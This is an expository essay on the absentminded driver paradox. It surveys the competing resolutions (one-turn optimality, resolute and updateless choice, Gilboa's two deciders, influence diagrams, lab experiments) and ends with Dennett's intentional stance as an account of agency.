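The driver's expected payoff rises from 4/3 in the bar to 8/5 when he reaches an exit. Adam Grove and Halpern, whose argument Piccione and Rubinstein summarize, point out that in the bar he would consider 4/3 a fair price for giving up the drive, but at an exit he would refuse it.

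In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) treat this as a separate puzzle. They replace the driver with a passenger who has no control over the car, which turns off at each intersection with probability 1/2. At the start and at each intersection, someone offers him a ticket for $30 that pays $100 if the car passes both intersections. At the start the chance of this is 1/4, so he expects to lose $5 by buying. At an intersection he puts the chance at 1/3, so he expects to gain $3.33. He learns nothing on the way, and he knew from the start that he would reach an intersection and buy there.

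Their explanation is that a passenger who buys at intersections buys twice if he reaches both. He ends up with one losing ticket on half his trips, two losing tickets on a quarter, and two winning tickets on the other quarter, for an average profit of $5 per trip. The ticket is a bad purchase at the first intersection and a good one at the second. Since he cannot tell them apart, he does well to buy at both, and he would have planned to do so from the start.

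Aumann and colleagues thus argue that the passenger acts differently at an intersection than at the start, but still does exactly what he planned at the start to do there. Similarly, the driver's higher valuation at an exit affects which bets he should accept there, but it doesn't give him a better turn to take.

The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz reaches a similar diagnosis by a different analysis in *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003). He argues that the case involves no serious inconsistency over time. He accepts that the driver's evaluation of his policies changes on the road, even though the driver expected all along that his circumstances would change. This suggests a danger that the driver might have reason to go back on the policy he adopted, which Rabinowicz argues is "only apparent".

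### What this makes of the driver

On this view, the driver decides rationally at each exit as well as in the bar. He wants the highest expected payoff, and his belief about where he is matches how often he is at each exit. No choice he could make at the exit in front of him would serve his goal better than following the plan. His behaviour can therefore be interpreted without supposing that he made all his decisions in the bar and only carries them out on the road. Whether his belief at one exit can be carried forward to the next is a separate question.

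But this makes the driver rational only in a weak sense. He is indifferent between exiting and continuing, so his belief and goal at an exit do not explain why he continues with probability 2/3. They would justify any other probability at that exit equally well. To explain the 2/3, we have to refer to his plan, or at least to his knowledge that he behaves the same way at the other exit. If he cannot randomize, he is not rational even in this weak sense, because no choice is then action-optimal, as Wei Dai notes in the blog post *The Absent-Minded Driver*.

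### Can one turn change while the other stays fixed?

This view depends on letting the driver change his choice at this exit while his choice at the other stays fixed. According to *Imperfect-Recall Games*, there is controversy over how a player should reason about past and future choices in the same information set.

Piccione and Rubinstein point out that no such assumption is needed with perfect recall. A person's beliefs then don't depend on which policy her earlier selves followed, and she can work out what her later selves will do by reasoning backwards from the end. But the driver's belief about where he is depends on how he behaves at the first exit, and he cannot reason backwards from the last decision because he cannot tell which one is last. Treating his choice at the other exit as independent of this one is therefore an extra premise, and it is hard to reconcile with his knowledge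 that he reasons the same way at both exits.

Aumann, Hart and Perry can answer that because the driver reasons similarly at both exits, his choice at one is evidence about his choice at the other but does not influence it. If he is at the second exit, his other turn is in the past. If he is at the first, he will have forgotten this decision by the time he reaches the second. Game theorists treat two identical players the same way: each expects the other to think alike but still takes the other's choice as given. Battigalli adopts the one-turn test partly because it fits this standard practice. The comparison does not fully answer the objection, because Piccione and Rubinstein doubt that a rational person must behave like a set of independent agents.

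Their own calculation is open to a similar complaint. The driver who prefers to switch from 2/3 to 1/3 applies the new probability to this exit and any later one. But his belief that he is at the first exit with probability 3/5 assumes that he used 2/3 at any earlier exit. If he reasons the same way at both exits, he should not assume that he will switch at a later exit but did not switch at an earlier one.

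The same difficulty affects their computer program, which lets the driver type N to replace its answer with another probability from then on. Typing N looks attractive only if he assumes that he typed Y at any earlier exit. But a driver disposed to type N would have done so at the first exit, and the program would not have asked him again. So if he is about to type N, he must be at the first exit, where no replacement is better than 2/3. The program also lets him control his later turn, which the original story does not. If typing N changed only the present turn, a driver whose program gave 2/3 would never gain by typing it.

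The one-turn view avoids this asymmetry by holding both earlier and later turns fixed. The driver could also avoid it by taking his present reasoning as a guide to what he does at both exits. But then he would be choosing the rule he follows whenever he comes to an exit, rather than deciding on a single turn.

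## The view that the driver chooses a policy

If the driver chooses a rule for every exit, then he chooses the number p. He picks 2/3, the value with the highest expected payoff. At each exit he only carries out this choice, by tossing a coin weighted to match and turning off or driving on depending on how it lands.

This view also gives an answer when the driver has no coin, a case in which no choice passes the one-turn test. He always continues, which is the better of his two policies. At an exit, turning off still looks worth 2, but he could get that 2 only by continuing at exits in general and turning off at this one, and neither policy does that.

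### Resolute choice

Philosophers call one version of this view resolute choice: a person keeps to a plan because it was the best plan. The idea comes from work on dynamic choice problems, in which a series of choices serves someone badly even though each seems to suit her concerns. *Dynamic Choice* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a person who wants to save for retirement but, at each chance to save, prefers to spend the money on one more small indulgence. She could lock the money away in advance, but if she is resolute, she can save without doing so.

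The philosopher Edward McClennen, who developed the idea of resolute choice, required a plan to be defensible both when the person makes it and when she acts on it, as *McClennen on Resolute Choice* explains. Coordinating over time saves resources that she values at both moments. According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen argued that a later self with different preferences has an incentive to follow the plan when resolute choice gives the best outcome for the earlier and later selves taken together.

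The driver fits this account more easily than the saver does, because he ranks home, motel and disastrous area the same way all night. At an exit he can still defend his plan by pointing out that no other rule for exits would earn him more per drive.

Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* describes the suspicion that commitment is "either redundant or irrational". It seems redundant if the person would choose the same option anyway, and irrational if she would not. The driver's plan is neither, at least by the one-turn calculation. That calculation leaves him indifferent at an exit, so he loses nothing by keeping to the plan, and the plan settles what he does.

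### The updateless treatment

In the blog post *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Wei Dai asks why Aumann, Hart and Perry devised a test for single turns when the driver could remember the best plan, or work it out again at each exit, and follow it. Wei Dai guesses that this simpler solution may have looked too obvious to publish, or that it may have seemed intuitively wrong to ignore the probability of being at the first exit.

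The post applies updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai had proposed earlier in 2009. An agent who follows this theory uses its initial probabilities, without revising them in light of what it observes, to find the best rule that covers every possible observation. It then follows that rule.

Wei Dai writes the driver's problem as a short computer program that calls the driver's decision procedure, S, up to twice. Each call supplies a fresh random string, which serves as the coin. The program converts the answers into the usual payoffs. S has access to this program and searches for the rule that gives the highest payoff averaged over all possible strings. This calculation doesn't use the driver's current location. The best rule returns "exit" for a third of the strings.

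An updateless driver still uses what he sees, but he decides in advance how to respond to it. In one version of the problem in *The absent-minded variations*, a story about a person who faces a series of such roads in a simulation, a notice sometimes identifies the first exit and never appears at the second. Suppose it appears at the first exit half the time. The driver should continue whenever he sees the notice, and continue with some probability p when he doesn't. He then passes the first exit with probability (1 + p)/2, and from there his expected payoff is 4 − 3p. The product of these is his overall expected payoff, which is highest at p = 1/6, where it is about 2.04. A driver who never gets a notice can expect at most 4/3.

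Theories of this kind are best known from problems in which someone has predicted the agent's choice, so the choice and the prediction are correlated. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* points out that the driver's problem has no predictor. His choices at the two exits match only because his memory is limited.

Choosing whole policies can also keep the driver from getting stuck with a bad one. In a comment on *CDT=EDT=UDT*, a blog post comparing causal, evidential and updateless decision theory, Wei Dai changes the payoffs to 1 at the first exit, 0 at the second and 2 at the motel. A driver who always turns off earns 1, and his policy passes the one-turn test. Since he always turns off, he must be at the first exit, and if he continued just this once, he would turn off at the second and get 0. He would earn 2 by always continuing, which he would see immediately if he compared policies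 but might never discover by comparing single turns.

The view requires that a best policy exists. *The absent-minded variations* describes another road, a ring with seven exits where only the sixth gives any payoff. The driver's expected payoff keeps rising as p, his probability of continuing at each exit, approaches 1, but at p = 1 he circles forever. He can improve on any p below 1, so he has no best policy.

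### Reaching 2/3 at an exit

The driver can also take account of where he might be and still arrive at 2/3, given two assumptions. The first is evidential decision theory, which judges an act by the outcome one should expect given that one does it. If the driver settles on some p at this exit, he should expect to use the same p at the other, because he reasons the same way at both. The second is halfing, which gives each possible journey its ordinary probability and divides that probability equally among the exits he visits on it.

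| Journey | Probability | Weight on being at the first exit | Weight on being at the second exit | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off at once | 1 − p | 1 − p | 0 | 0 |
| Continue, then turn off | p(1 − p) | p(1 − p)/2 | p(1 − p)/2 | 4 |
| Continue twice | p² | p²/2 | p²/2 | 1 |

To value a choice of p, he multiplies each weight by the payoff of its journey and adds the results. The journey home contributes two equal parts, which together make 4p(1 − p). The journey to the motel also contributes two parts, which make p². The total is

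4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

the formula he used in the bar, so the best p is again 2/3. Dividing a journey's probability among its exits makes no difference once he adds the parts back together. Caspar Oesterheld explains the calculation in this way in a comment on *CDT=EDT=UDT*, and notes that the philosophers Rachael Briggs and Wolfgang Schwarz had published the same point.

At p = 2/3 the weights on the first exit are 1/3, 1/9 and 2/9, which add up to 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein's halfer had the same belief but preferred p = 5/12, because Piccione and Rubinstein kept his belief fixed while he compared values of p. Here the belief changes with the p he is considering.

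They also assumed that if he is at the first exit, his coin sends him onward with its usual probability. In *The Absentminded Driver*, Schwarz (2008) shows that a halfer cannot assume this. The 2/3 weight on the first exit is split equally between journeys on which the driver turns off there and journeys on which he continues. On learning that he is at the first exit, he should therefore think himself only 1/2 likely to continue, even though he has not yet tossed the coin and knows that it favours continuing two to one. In general, the probability drops from p to p/(2 − p). Schwarz accepts this result and concludes that the paradox arises only for thirders. A reader who finds the result incredible has reason to doubt the derivation but not the plan, because the driver can justify the plan without any belief about his location.

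An advantage of this view is that the driver values every coin the same in the bar and at an exit, including the coin for the best plan, which he values at 4/3. Schwarz notes that if a coin's value rose on the road, a trader could make a sure profit by buying it from the driver beforehand and selling it back to him at an exit.

Halfing can also lose the driver money when he considers bets one at a time. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a case in which chance picks, with equal probability, a journey with one decision point or a journey with two. At each point someone offers a bet that pays $1.10 on the short journey and loses $1 on the long one. A halfer gives each journey probability 1/2, so he expects to gain 5 cents and accepts. But on the long journey he accepts twice and loses $2, so he loses an average of 45 cents per trip. Under the evidential assumption, he treats accepting now as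 accepting every time, so he counts the $2 loss and refuses.

Wei Dai points out in comments on *CDT=EDT=UDT* that the combination coordinates choices only between points that look the same. The woman who hides her spare key has to coordinate a choice in the morning with one in the evening, and these look different to her. Suppose the key rusts in the flowerpot, so the mat is better. If she expects to look in the flowerpot tonight, she will still hide the key there this morning, and if she thinks she hid it there, she will look there. To switch to the mat, she has to choose both actions as one policy.

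### Does reaching an exit change anything?

Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, reject the assumption that the driver learns nothing on the road. They divide the night into two periods. In the second period he is either at the second exit or already on the way to the disastrous area. When he sees an exit, he can rule out the latter. Updating on this by their method leads him to prefer p ≈ 0.53. They argue that he therefore cannot rationally commit to 2/3, because he would regret it at the exit. He also cannot rationally commit to 0.53 in the bar, where 2/3 is better. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he expected the sirens to make him irrational. The driver cannot justify committing himself in this way, because he expects to be rational at the exits.

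A driver who follows this argument does worse, averaging about 1.28 per drive instead of 1.33. The calculation behind 0.53 gives extra weight to drives that pass through both exits. A commenter on Wei Dai's post points out that such a drive involves two decisions but yields only one payoff.

*The absent-minded variations* shows the effect by adding a third stop. A driver who turns off at the first exit now faces another choice that looks just like the others, but he gets 0 whatever he does there. Every drive now contains exactly two choices, and the method that gave 0.53 gives 2/3. The added choice should not affect how he drives on the highway, because it makes no difference to his payoff.

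Milano and Perea acknowledge that another way of updating, called imaging, recovers 2/3. When the driver rules out a possibility, he moves its probability to the most similar remaining one, which here is an earlier moment of the same journey. This produces the weights in the table above. They object that someone can offer such a driver a set of bets that guarantees him a loss. But their proof assumes that he values each bet at an exit separately, as the halfer did when he lost 45 cents. It also restricts only his betting odds. A driver who uses p = 2/3 and, at an exit, gives odds of four to one that he will reach home or the motel meets their condition, so the proof does not count against his plan.

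Schwarz raises a more general doubt in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* about the principle that a person's separate acts should add up to an optimal plan. One can expect the principle to fail when the person's preferences at different points conflict, and it becomes problematic when beliefs change in odd ways, as the driver's do. The driver's preferences don't conflict, since he wants the same thing at both exits. His beliefs are a problem only if he has to act on them, and the updateless driver does not.

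### What has the goal

On this view, the policy and whatever selected it together have a goal, and we should judge them by how well they serve it rather than judge a single turn. Even the best driver turns off into the disastrous area on a third of his drives, and we could fault him for this only by showing that he should have used a different p.

He also does not need beliefs that change along the way. He has to know the layout of the road, the payoffs, and that he will not be able to tell the exits apart, and none of this changes between the bar and the second exit. An observer who updates the driver's supposed beliefs after the first exit will conclude that he ought to turn off at the next one, but this does not count against a driver whose policy never depended on such an update.

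The drawback of this view is that beliefs about one's present situation, which ordinarily guide action, play no part in the decision. Wei Dai concedes in the discussion below the post that updateless decision theory gives the right answer here but "epistemically it doesn't seem very satisfying".

### Is the driver only a mechanism?

If the driver chooses nothing at the exits, he may seem to be a mechanism that executes a choice made elsewhere. Milano and Perea say that a driver who must stick to a plan is "effectively occupying the role of a passenger", because he no longer controls where the car goes.

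The description fits a driver who has written 2/3 into a device and lets the device steer. It fits less well if he works out the best probability of continuing again at each exit, as Wei Dai suggests. Suppose that between the bar and the first exit he learns that the motel is worth 2, which is more than he thought. The device still continues with probability 2/3, which now earns 16/9 on average. The driver who recalculates finds that he should always continue, and earns 2. His reasoning at the exit changes what he does there, so he is choosing how to act at exits, including the one he is at.

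This reply is limited because recalculating fails when two plans tie, as in Halpern and Pass's guessing problem. Even if the driver recalculates, a coin toss still determines whether he turns. Someone who thinks an agent must settle each particular act will therefore not accept that the driver is an agent at the exits.

### Is the selector the real agent?

Nothing so far requires the driver to select p himself. In Isbell's version of the problem, an organisation chooses the instruction and its members follow it. A designer could likewise build a car that continues with probability 2/3. The designer's wish that the car get home would then best explain its behaviour, so one might call the designer the agent and the car a tool.

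The selector need not understand the road. Suppose a training process starts the car at p = 0.5 and, after each batch of drives, adds a tenth of the payoff curve's slope, 4 − 6p, to p. Then p rises to 0.6, 0.64 and 0.656, and continues towards 2/3. A commenter on *The absent-minded variations* compares p to the weights of a neural network, which training adjusts in a similar way. The payoff measure shapes the policy, but the training process has no beliefs about exits and no plan for getting home, so calling it the agent instead of the car would not identify anything that reasons.

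A defender of the policy view can reply that the selector and the policy form one unit, and that neither is the agent alone. This reply is easy to make in the original story, because the man in the bar and the man at the exit are the same person with the same wish. It is also plausible for a car that is still being trained, since p will change if the road does. But if the designer fixes p and ends the training, the car will keep using 2/3 even on a road where that value is terrible. The unit that could have corrected p no longer exists, leaving only a record of an earlier choice.

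The reply makes agency depend on history. Two cars could both continue with probability 2/3, one because someone chose that number for this road and the other because of a manufacturing fault. On the policy view, only the first belongs to something with a goal. But the cars behave identically at every exit, so McGregor and colleagues' observer, who looks only at behaviour, could not tell them apart.

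## The view that several deciders share one rule

Gilboa thinks the driver's problem is set up wrongly, because the path crosses one information set twice. In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, he argues that decision theory has always ruled this out, often implicitly. To make the driver's story fit this rule, he replaces the one driver with two deciders.

### Two deciders in a random order

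Two deciders, Ann and Ben, want what the driver wants and know the road as he does. Before the drive, chance picks one of them, with equal probability, to decide at the first exit. The other decides at the second exit if the car gets that far. Neither learns the order. When Ann has to decide, she may be at the first exit, or at the second because Ben continued. These two points are in the same information set but lie on different branches, like the two evenings of the woman with the key, so Ann acts at most once on any drive.

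Suppose Ann continues with probability p and Ben with probability q. If Ann goes first, their expected payoff is 4p(1 − q) + pq. If Ben goes first, it is 4q(1 − p) + pq. The average of the two is

2p + 2q − 3pq.

Ann controls only p, and the payoff's slope in p is 2 − 3q. She should continue for certain if q is below 2/3, turn off for certain if q is above 2/3, and is indifferent if q equals 2/3. Ben's choice depends on p in the same way. In an equilibrium, neither can raise the payoff by changing alone. The only equilibrium in which both use the same probability is p = q = 2/3, which earns 4/3, the same as the driver's best plan.

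Unlike the driver, Ann learns something when her turn comes, because on some drives it never does. She is certain to have a turn if she goes first, but if Ben goes first, she has one only if he continues. Her chance of a turn is therefore (1 + q)/2. Once she has one, ordinary updating gives a probability of 1/(1 + q) that she is at the first exit, which is the thirder's belief. Dividing 2 − 3q by her chance of a turn gives her expected gain from continuing, (4 − 6q)/(1 + q), the same as in the one-turn test. Deck and Sarangi (2006), in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*, credit Lipman with showing that Gilboa's approach and that of Aumann, Hart and Perry reduce to the same calculations.

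The model also explains why the drive seems to be worth 8/5 at an exit and only 4/3 in the bar. When both deciders use 2/3, Ann gets no turn on one drive in six, because Ben has already turned off at the first exit for a payoff of 0. Getting a turn rules those drives out, which raises her expected payoff from 4/3 to 8/5. But this explanation depends on a possibility Gilboa added, that a decider may never get a turn. The original driver always reaches an exit, so reaching one gives him no reason to expect a higher payoff.

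### What sharing a rule costs

Ann and Ben have two other equilibria. In one, Ann always continues and Ben always turns off, so they get home when Ann goes first and earn 0 when Ben does, for an average of 2. If Ben switched to continuing, they would always end up at the motel and earn 1. If Ann switched to turning off, they would always earn 0. The other equilibrium swaps their roles and also earns an average of 2.

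A driver who must follow the same rule at both turns can earn at most 4/3 on average, which is 2/3 less than Ann and Ben can earn. Ann and Ben don't know who will act first. They do better only because each knows which of the two deciders he or she is, so they can follow different rules.

The driver could do as well with very little help. Suppose someone puts a red sign at one exit and a blue sign at the other, picking at random which goes where. The driver can't tell from the colours which exit comes first, but he can now continue at red and turn off at blue, which earns 2 on average. Tossing a coin at each exit is less useful because both tosses may come out the same.

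Sharing a rule does not always lower the payoff. If the motel were worth 3, the driver could earn 3 by always continuing, while a pair who divided the roles would still earn only 2.

Piccione and Rubinstein object to the extra equilibria in Gilboa's model because the original driver cannot earn 2. Gilboa can exclude them by considering only equilibria in which both deciders use the same probability. But this restriction is justified because Ann and Ben stand for one man who reasons the same way at both exits. A game between two independent players omits this fact, so Gilboa has to add it back to recover the driver's best plan.

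### One player for each information set

Game theorists had long treated several people as one player, or one person as several. In their 1944 book on game theory, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern treated bridge as a game between two players, each a partnership of two people who see different cards. In 1975 Reinhard Selten instead split each person into agents, one for each of the person's information sets. Each agent is a separate player who receives the same payoffs as that person.

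Selten's method, like the usual multiself approach, treats the driver as one person, but Gilboa gives each turn its own decider. He needs the random order so that the two deciders are in the same position. If Ann always met the first exit and knew it, she would continue, Ben would turn off at the second, and they would earn 4 on every drive.

### Diagrams that show the rule

A game tree shows which decision points share an information set but not the rule that covers them. Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023), in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, draw the rule as well. An influence diagram is a network of nodes joined by arrows, with circles for chance events, squares for decisions and diamonds for payoffs. The paper uses a version that adds a node for each decision rule, with an arrow to every decision the rule governs. Each arrow represents a separate random draw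 from the rule's probabilities.

In these diagrams, a decider is absent-minded if one of his rule nodes has arrows to more than one decision, as the driver's does. If he has forgotten an earlier choice but has a separate rule for each decision, he is only forgetful.

Fox and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin game between Alice and Bob. In one version, Bob submits a move in advance and has to confirm it on the day, when he no longer remembers what he submitted. He knows whether he is submitting or confirming, so he can have a separate rule for each. In the other version, Bob sees a coin heads up and cannot remember whether he has already had a chance to turn it over, so he needs one rule for both occasions. The diagrams of the two versions differ only in their rule nodes.

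Two decisions can share a rule only if they have the same options and the decider has the same kind of information at each. Gilboa's model would need two rule nodes, one for Ann and one for Ben. Requiring Ann and Ben to use the same probability amounts to merging the nodes.

The diagrams also distinguish a driver who randomizes at each exit from one who randomizes once, in the bar, and then does the same thing at both exits. The second driver can only mix "always exit" with "always continue", so he earns at most 1. Together with Gilboa's model, this gives four levels of payoff for the same road.

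| What the rules allow | Best expected payoff |
|---|---|
| One random choice in the bar, which settles both exits | 1 |
| One rule, with a fresh random draw at each exit | 4/3 |
| A separate rule for each of two deciders, who act in random order | 2 |
| A separate rule for each exit | 4 |

Fox and colleagues apply the same diagrams to teams, which they call absent-minded if a member does not know whether a teammate has already acted. They also apply them to players who move through a series of states and must respond to each state in the same way whenever it comes up. In this second kind of game, a shared rule can remove an equilibrium as well as lower a payoff. If the game goes on forever, an equilibrium is guaranteed when the players can change their rules from one step to the next, but there may be none when they must keep the same rules.

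### Optimal among symmetric policies

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, study teams whose members have the same goal, are interchangeable and all use the same policy. They prove that if no small change to the shared policy raises the team's payoff, then no member can raise it by changing their own policy while the others keep theirs, however large the change.

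The example of Ann and Ben shows why. When they raise their common probability slightly, the payoff changes by the sum of Ann's effect and Ben's, which are equal because the two are interchangeable. At the best common probability, 2/3, the sum is zero, so each effect is zero. With Ben's probability held at 2/3, the payoff is a linear function of Ann's, because she acts at most once. Its slope is zero at 2/3 and therefore everywhere, so even a large change by Ann alone makes no difference.

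The result does not cover changes that two members make together. If Ann raises her probability by ε and Ben lowers his by ε, the payoff rises by 3ε². Emmons and colleagues identify broad classes of games in which joint changes like this can improve a randomizing policy that is optimal among symmetric policies.

Suppose that Ann and Ben start at 0.67 and 0.66 and learn separately, each making small adjustments that raise the payoff. The slope for Ann is 2 − 3(0.66) = 0.02, so she moves up. The slope for Ben is 2 − 3(0.67) = −0.01, so he moves down. The gap grows until Ann always continues and Ben always turns off. If they have to use the same number, the same kind of learning takes them to 2/3 and keeps them there. So p = 2/3 is the best policy when they have to use the same number, but they can do better without that constraint.

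### Is the team an agent?

If the driver is a team, the team might be the agent even if neither member is. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set out conditions for this in *Group Agency* (2011). They say an agent, whether a person or a group, must represent how things are, have aims for how things should be, and be able to use the two together to act when the world does not match its aims.

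Pettit's work shows why groups often find it hard to act coherently. Suppose three directors vote on whether a bridge is unsafe and whether a repair would work, and each favours the repair only if they believe both claims. One director believes both, another believes only that the bridge is unsafe, and the third believes only that the repair would work. A majority accepts each claim, but a majority also votes against the repair. To act coherently, the group needs a way to form a view that can differ from the majority's view on a particular question. Pettit takes this as a reason to credit such groups with minds of their own.

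Ann and Ben don't have this difficulty. They agree about the road and the payoffs, so it is easy to ascribe beliefs and a goal to the pair. But the pair fails the last condition, because it can't respond as a group to anything that happens during the drive. When Ann continues at the first exit, she has the information that would get them home, but Ben can't use it at the second.

Over many drives, a team may meet all three conditions. Isbell's organisation could review the results and issue a new instruction when the road changes. The organisation would then be an agent when it reviews and instructs, while its members at the exits only carry out the instruction.

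### Is a person a series of deciders?

Gilboa's two deciders may seem less artificial if a person is a series of time-slices, each existing only briefly. The philosopher Brian Hedden defends a view of rationality along these lines in *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015). On this view, what a person ought to do now depends on her present state of mind, and rationality does not require her to agree with her earlier and later selves any more than with other people. Everyone would then be something like a team, whose members usually pass on what they know through memory. The driver would differ only in being unable to pass on the fact that he has already driven by an exit.

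Dividing the driver into time-slices would give him a reason to treat his other decision as someone else's. But the deciders in Gilboa's game are not time-slices, because the game chooses at random who goes first, while the earlier time-slice always meets the first exit. No such random choice happens on the road. Gilboa's model uses it to represent the driver's uncertainty about which slice he is, as if that uncertainty were a chance event before the drive.

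Piccione and Rubinstein object that the two-agent game "fits neither any physical description nor any reasonable perception of the situation". They find it hard to believe that anyone would think of himself as two selves, equally likely to act first, each taking the other's behaviour as given. They quote Gilboa as saying that one can observe the terms of his analysis only by introspection. Experiments can show whether people in the driver's position behave as the model predicts, but they can't settle what the driver is.

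### Testing the model with pairs

In *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, Huck and Müller (2000) argue that standard experimental methods cannot make people absent-minded, or check whether they are. They therefore tested Gilboa's version, in which nobody has to forget anything. Two participants formed a team and received the same payoff. They were randomly assigned to different exits, and each chose without knowing which exit was theirs or whether their partner had already acted.

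Huck and Müller ran this game in two ways. When participants kept changing partners at random, their behaviour strongly supported the symmetric equilibrium, which is also the driver's best plan. In the other version, Deck and Sarangi report, the same two people played together repeatedly and settled into different roles, with one exiting and the other continuing. Both results fit the theory well, because strangers have no way to agree on who should exit, but partners who meet again can learn to divide the roles.

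The experiment shows that pairs of people can reach both kinds of equilibrium in Gilboa's model, but not that one forgetful person reasons as a pair does. Deck and Sarangi add that participants were also deciding about someone else's money. Some people like to leave others a decision to make, which would lead them to continue more often than they would if driving alone.

### Making people forget

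Deck and Sarangi tried to produce real absent-mindedness by dividing people's attention. They recruited 54 undergraduates at the University of Arkansas and gave them handheld devices in busy places such as the student union. Each participant saw 15 road maps twice, for five seconds each time. While choosing whether to exit or stay, they also had to match a letter on the same screen for ten cents. Their first choice on each map applied to the first exit, and their second choice applied to the second exit.

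The participants then took a memory test. On average, they correctly sorted 7.53 out of 14 maps into seen and new, not counting the maps at the very beginning and end of the series. Guessing would have given 7. In the last phase, they chose one action for both exits on four of the maps, as if programming a car in advance.

One map used the driver's payoffs with 1 added to each. The best plan here is to exit with probability 1/3, but 65% of participants took the first exit. Of all participants, 54% programmed the car to stay but then took the first exit themselves.

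On this map, 65% of participants exited the first time they saw it and 65% the second time, as one would expect if they couldn't tell the exits apart. But 51% exited both times and 22% stayed both times. If everyone had followed one shared rule, tossing the same weighted coin afresh each time, the figures would have been about 42% and 12%. So participants probably differed in how inclined they were to exit, and the overall rate of 65% need not be anyone's own rule.

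The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of the paradox. First, participants could randomize separately at each exit when they chose exit by exit, but not when they programmed the car, because a single choice then applied to both exits. The gap between plan and behaviour may therefore partly reflect a difference in the available policies. Second, participants exited too often on a map where the paradox should not arise, which paid 2 at the first exit, 5 at the second and 4 at the end of the road. Someone who planned to stay on the road would have had no reason to change her mind at an exit, since exiting was worth 3.5 on average and staying was worth 4, but 64% took the first exit.

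### Comparing plans with choices at the exits

In *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, Levati, Uhl and Zultan let participants randomize in the same way when planning and when acting. They tested 144 students in Jena, Germany, in 2009, with no time limit. For each map, a participant filled an imaginary urn with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue", and the computer drew one ball at each exit. In the planning stage, the participant filled one urn for both exits. In the action stage, every map appeared twice among 144 decisions, and the participant filled a new urn each time.

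For half the participants, the first urn always applied to the first exit. For the other half, chance determined which urn applied to which exit, so remembering a map gave no clue to the exit. Half of each group also had to guess which exit they were at and bet on the guess.

Ten of the road layouts could produce the paradox. On all ten, and in all four groups, participants on average continued less often in the action stage than they had planned. One layout multiplied the driver's payoffs by ten, so the best plan was to continue 67% of the time.

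| Group | Planned chance of continuing | Chance chosen at the exits |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, with guesses | 78% | 44% |
| Fixed order, no guesses | 77% | 53% |
| Random order, with guesses | 74% | 69% |
| Random order, no guesses | 80% | 76% |

The change is in the direction that Piccione and Rubinstein's paradox suggests, but it is much smaller. In their calculation, the driver's probability of continuing falls from 2/3 to 1/3, while the groups in random order changed by only about four or five percentage points, and the change in the last row was not statistically significant.

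Another layout, which paid 20, 50 and 30, helps to distinguish between the accounts. The best plan was to continue 75% of the time, but participants planned to continue only 61% to 64% of the time. A participant who took her other turn as given, as Gilboa's deciders do, should always have continued, because the probability of continuing at the other turn was below 75%. One who followed her plan would have continued as often as she had planned. But participants continued less often than they had planned, between 42% and 58% of the time. These group averages may hide people who did reason in one of these ways, but most participants do not seem to have been playing Gilboa's equilibrium or following a plan.

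Levati and colleagues also found evidence for a simpler explanation than Piccione and Rubinstein's. People seem to have acted partly as if they knew which exit they were at. Participants who guessed that they were at the second exit continued less often than those who guessed the first, even in the random-order group, where guesses were no better than chance. With the driver's payoffs, that group continued 75% of the time after guessing the first exit and 59% after guessing the second. On a layout that paid 50, 10 and 30, where the best plan is always to exit, participants continued only 2% of the time when planning but 23% when acting. Continuing would have been right if they had known that they were at the second exit.

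The random-order version is in effect Gilboa's game with one person in both roles. With the driver's payoffs, a participant who filled one urn with "continue" balls and the other with "exit" balls would have earned 20 on average, compared with 13.3 from the best single rule. She would have had to remember which choice she had already made for a map. Levati and colleagues found no sign that participants did this, which would have pulled the average chance of continuing towards 50%. Huck and Müller's fixed pairs learned to divide the roles because each partner could keep the same role from one round to the next.

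## The view that agency is an interpretation

On the fifth view of the driver, people call something an agent when they find beliefs and a goal that would make sense of what it does. Levati and colleagues reasoned this way when they had to work out from people's choices what those people might have believed about where they were.

### The intentional stance

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, a person reasons from what the thing is made of and how matter behaves, as a cook does when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, she ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will work as its designer intended. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, she treats the thing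 as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. A chess player does this when she expects a computer to leave her knight alone because it would lose a rook by taking it.

Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts is a believer in the fullest sense. Whether the stance works is an objective fact, even though people can choose whether to adopt it. He imagines Martians who can predict, from physics alone, every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords when the broker orders 500 shares. Many different movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Martians who fail to see this have missed a real pattern, however accurate their predictions.

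The stance needs some limit, because one could also treat a lectern as an agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because this interpretation predicts nothing we did not already know. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a related test. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many stimuli. No single chemical explanation covers just these cases, but the animal's wish for food does, so mentioning the wish adds to our understanding. A thermostat fails the test because one mechanism accounts for everything it does.

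Dennett's standard also distinguishes the device that steers with a fixed p = 2/3 from the driver who works out his best policy again at each exit, although the two behave alike on the original road. An observer who knows the device's setting cannot predict its behaviour any better by adding that the car wants to get home. But if she interprets the driver as wanting the highest payoff, she can predict how he will respond to news about the motel, which she could not do from a count of his past turns.

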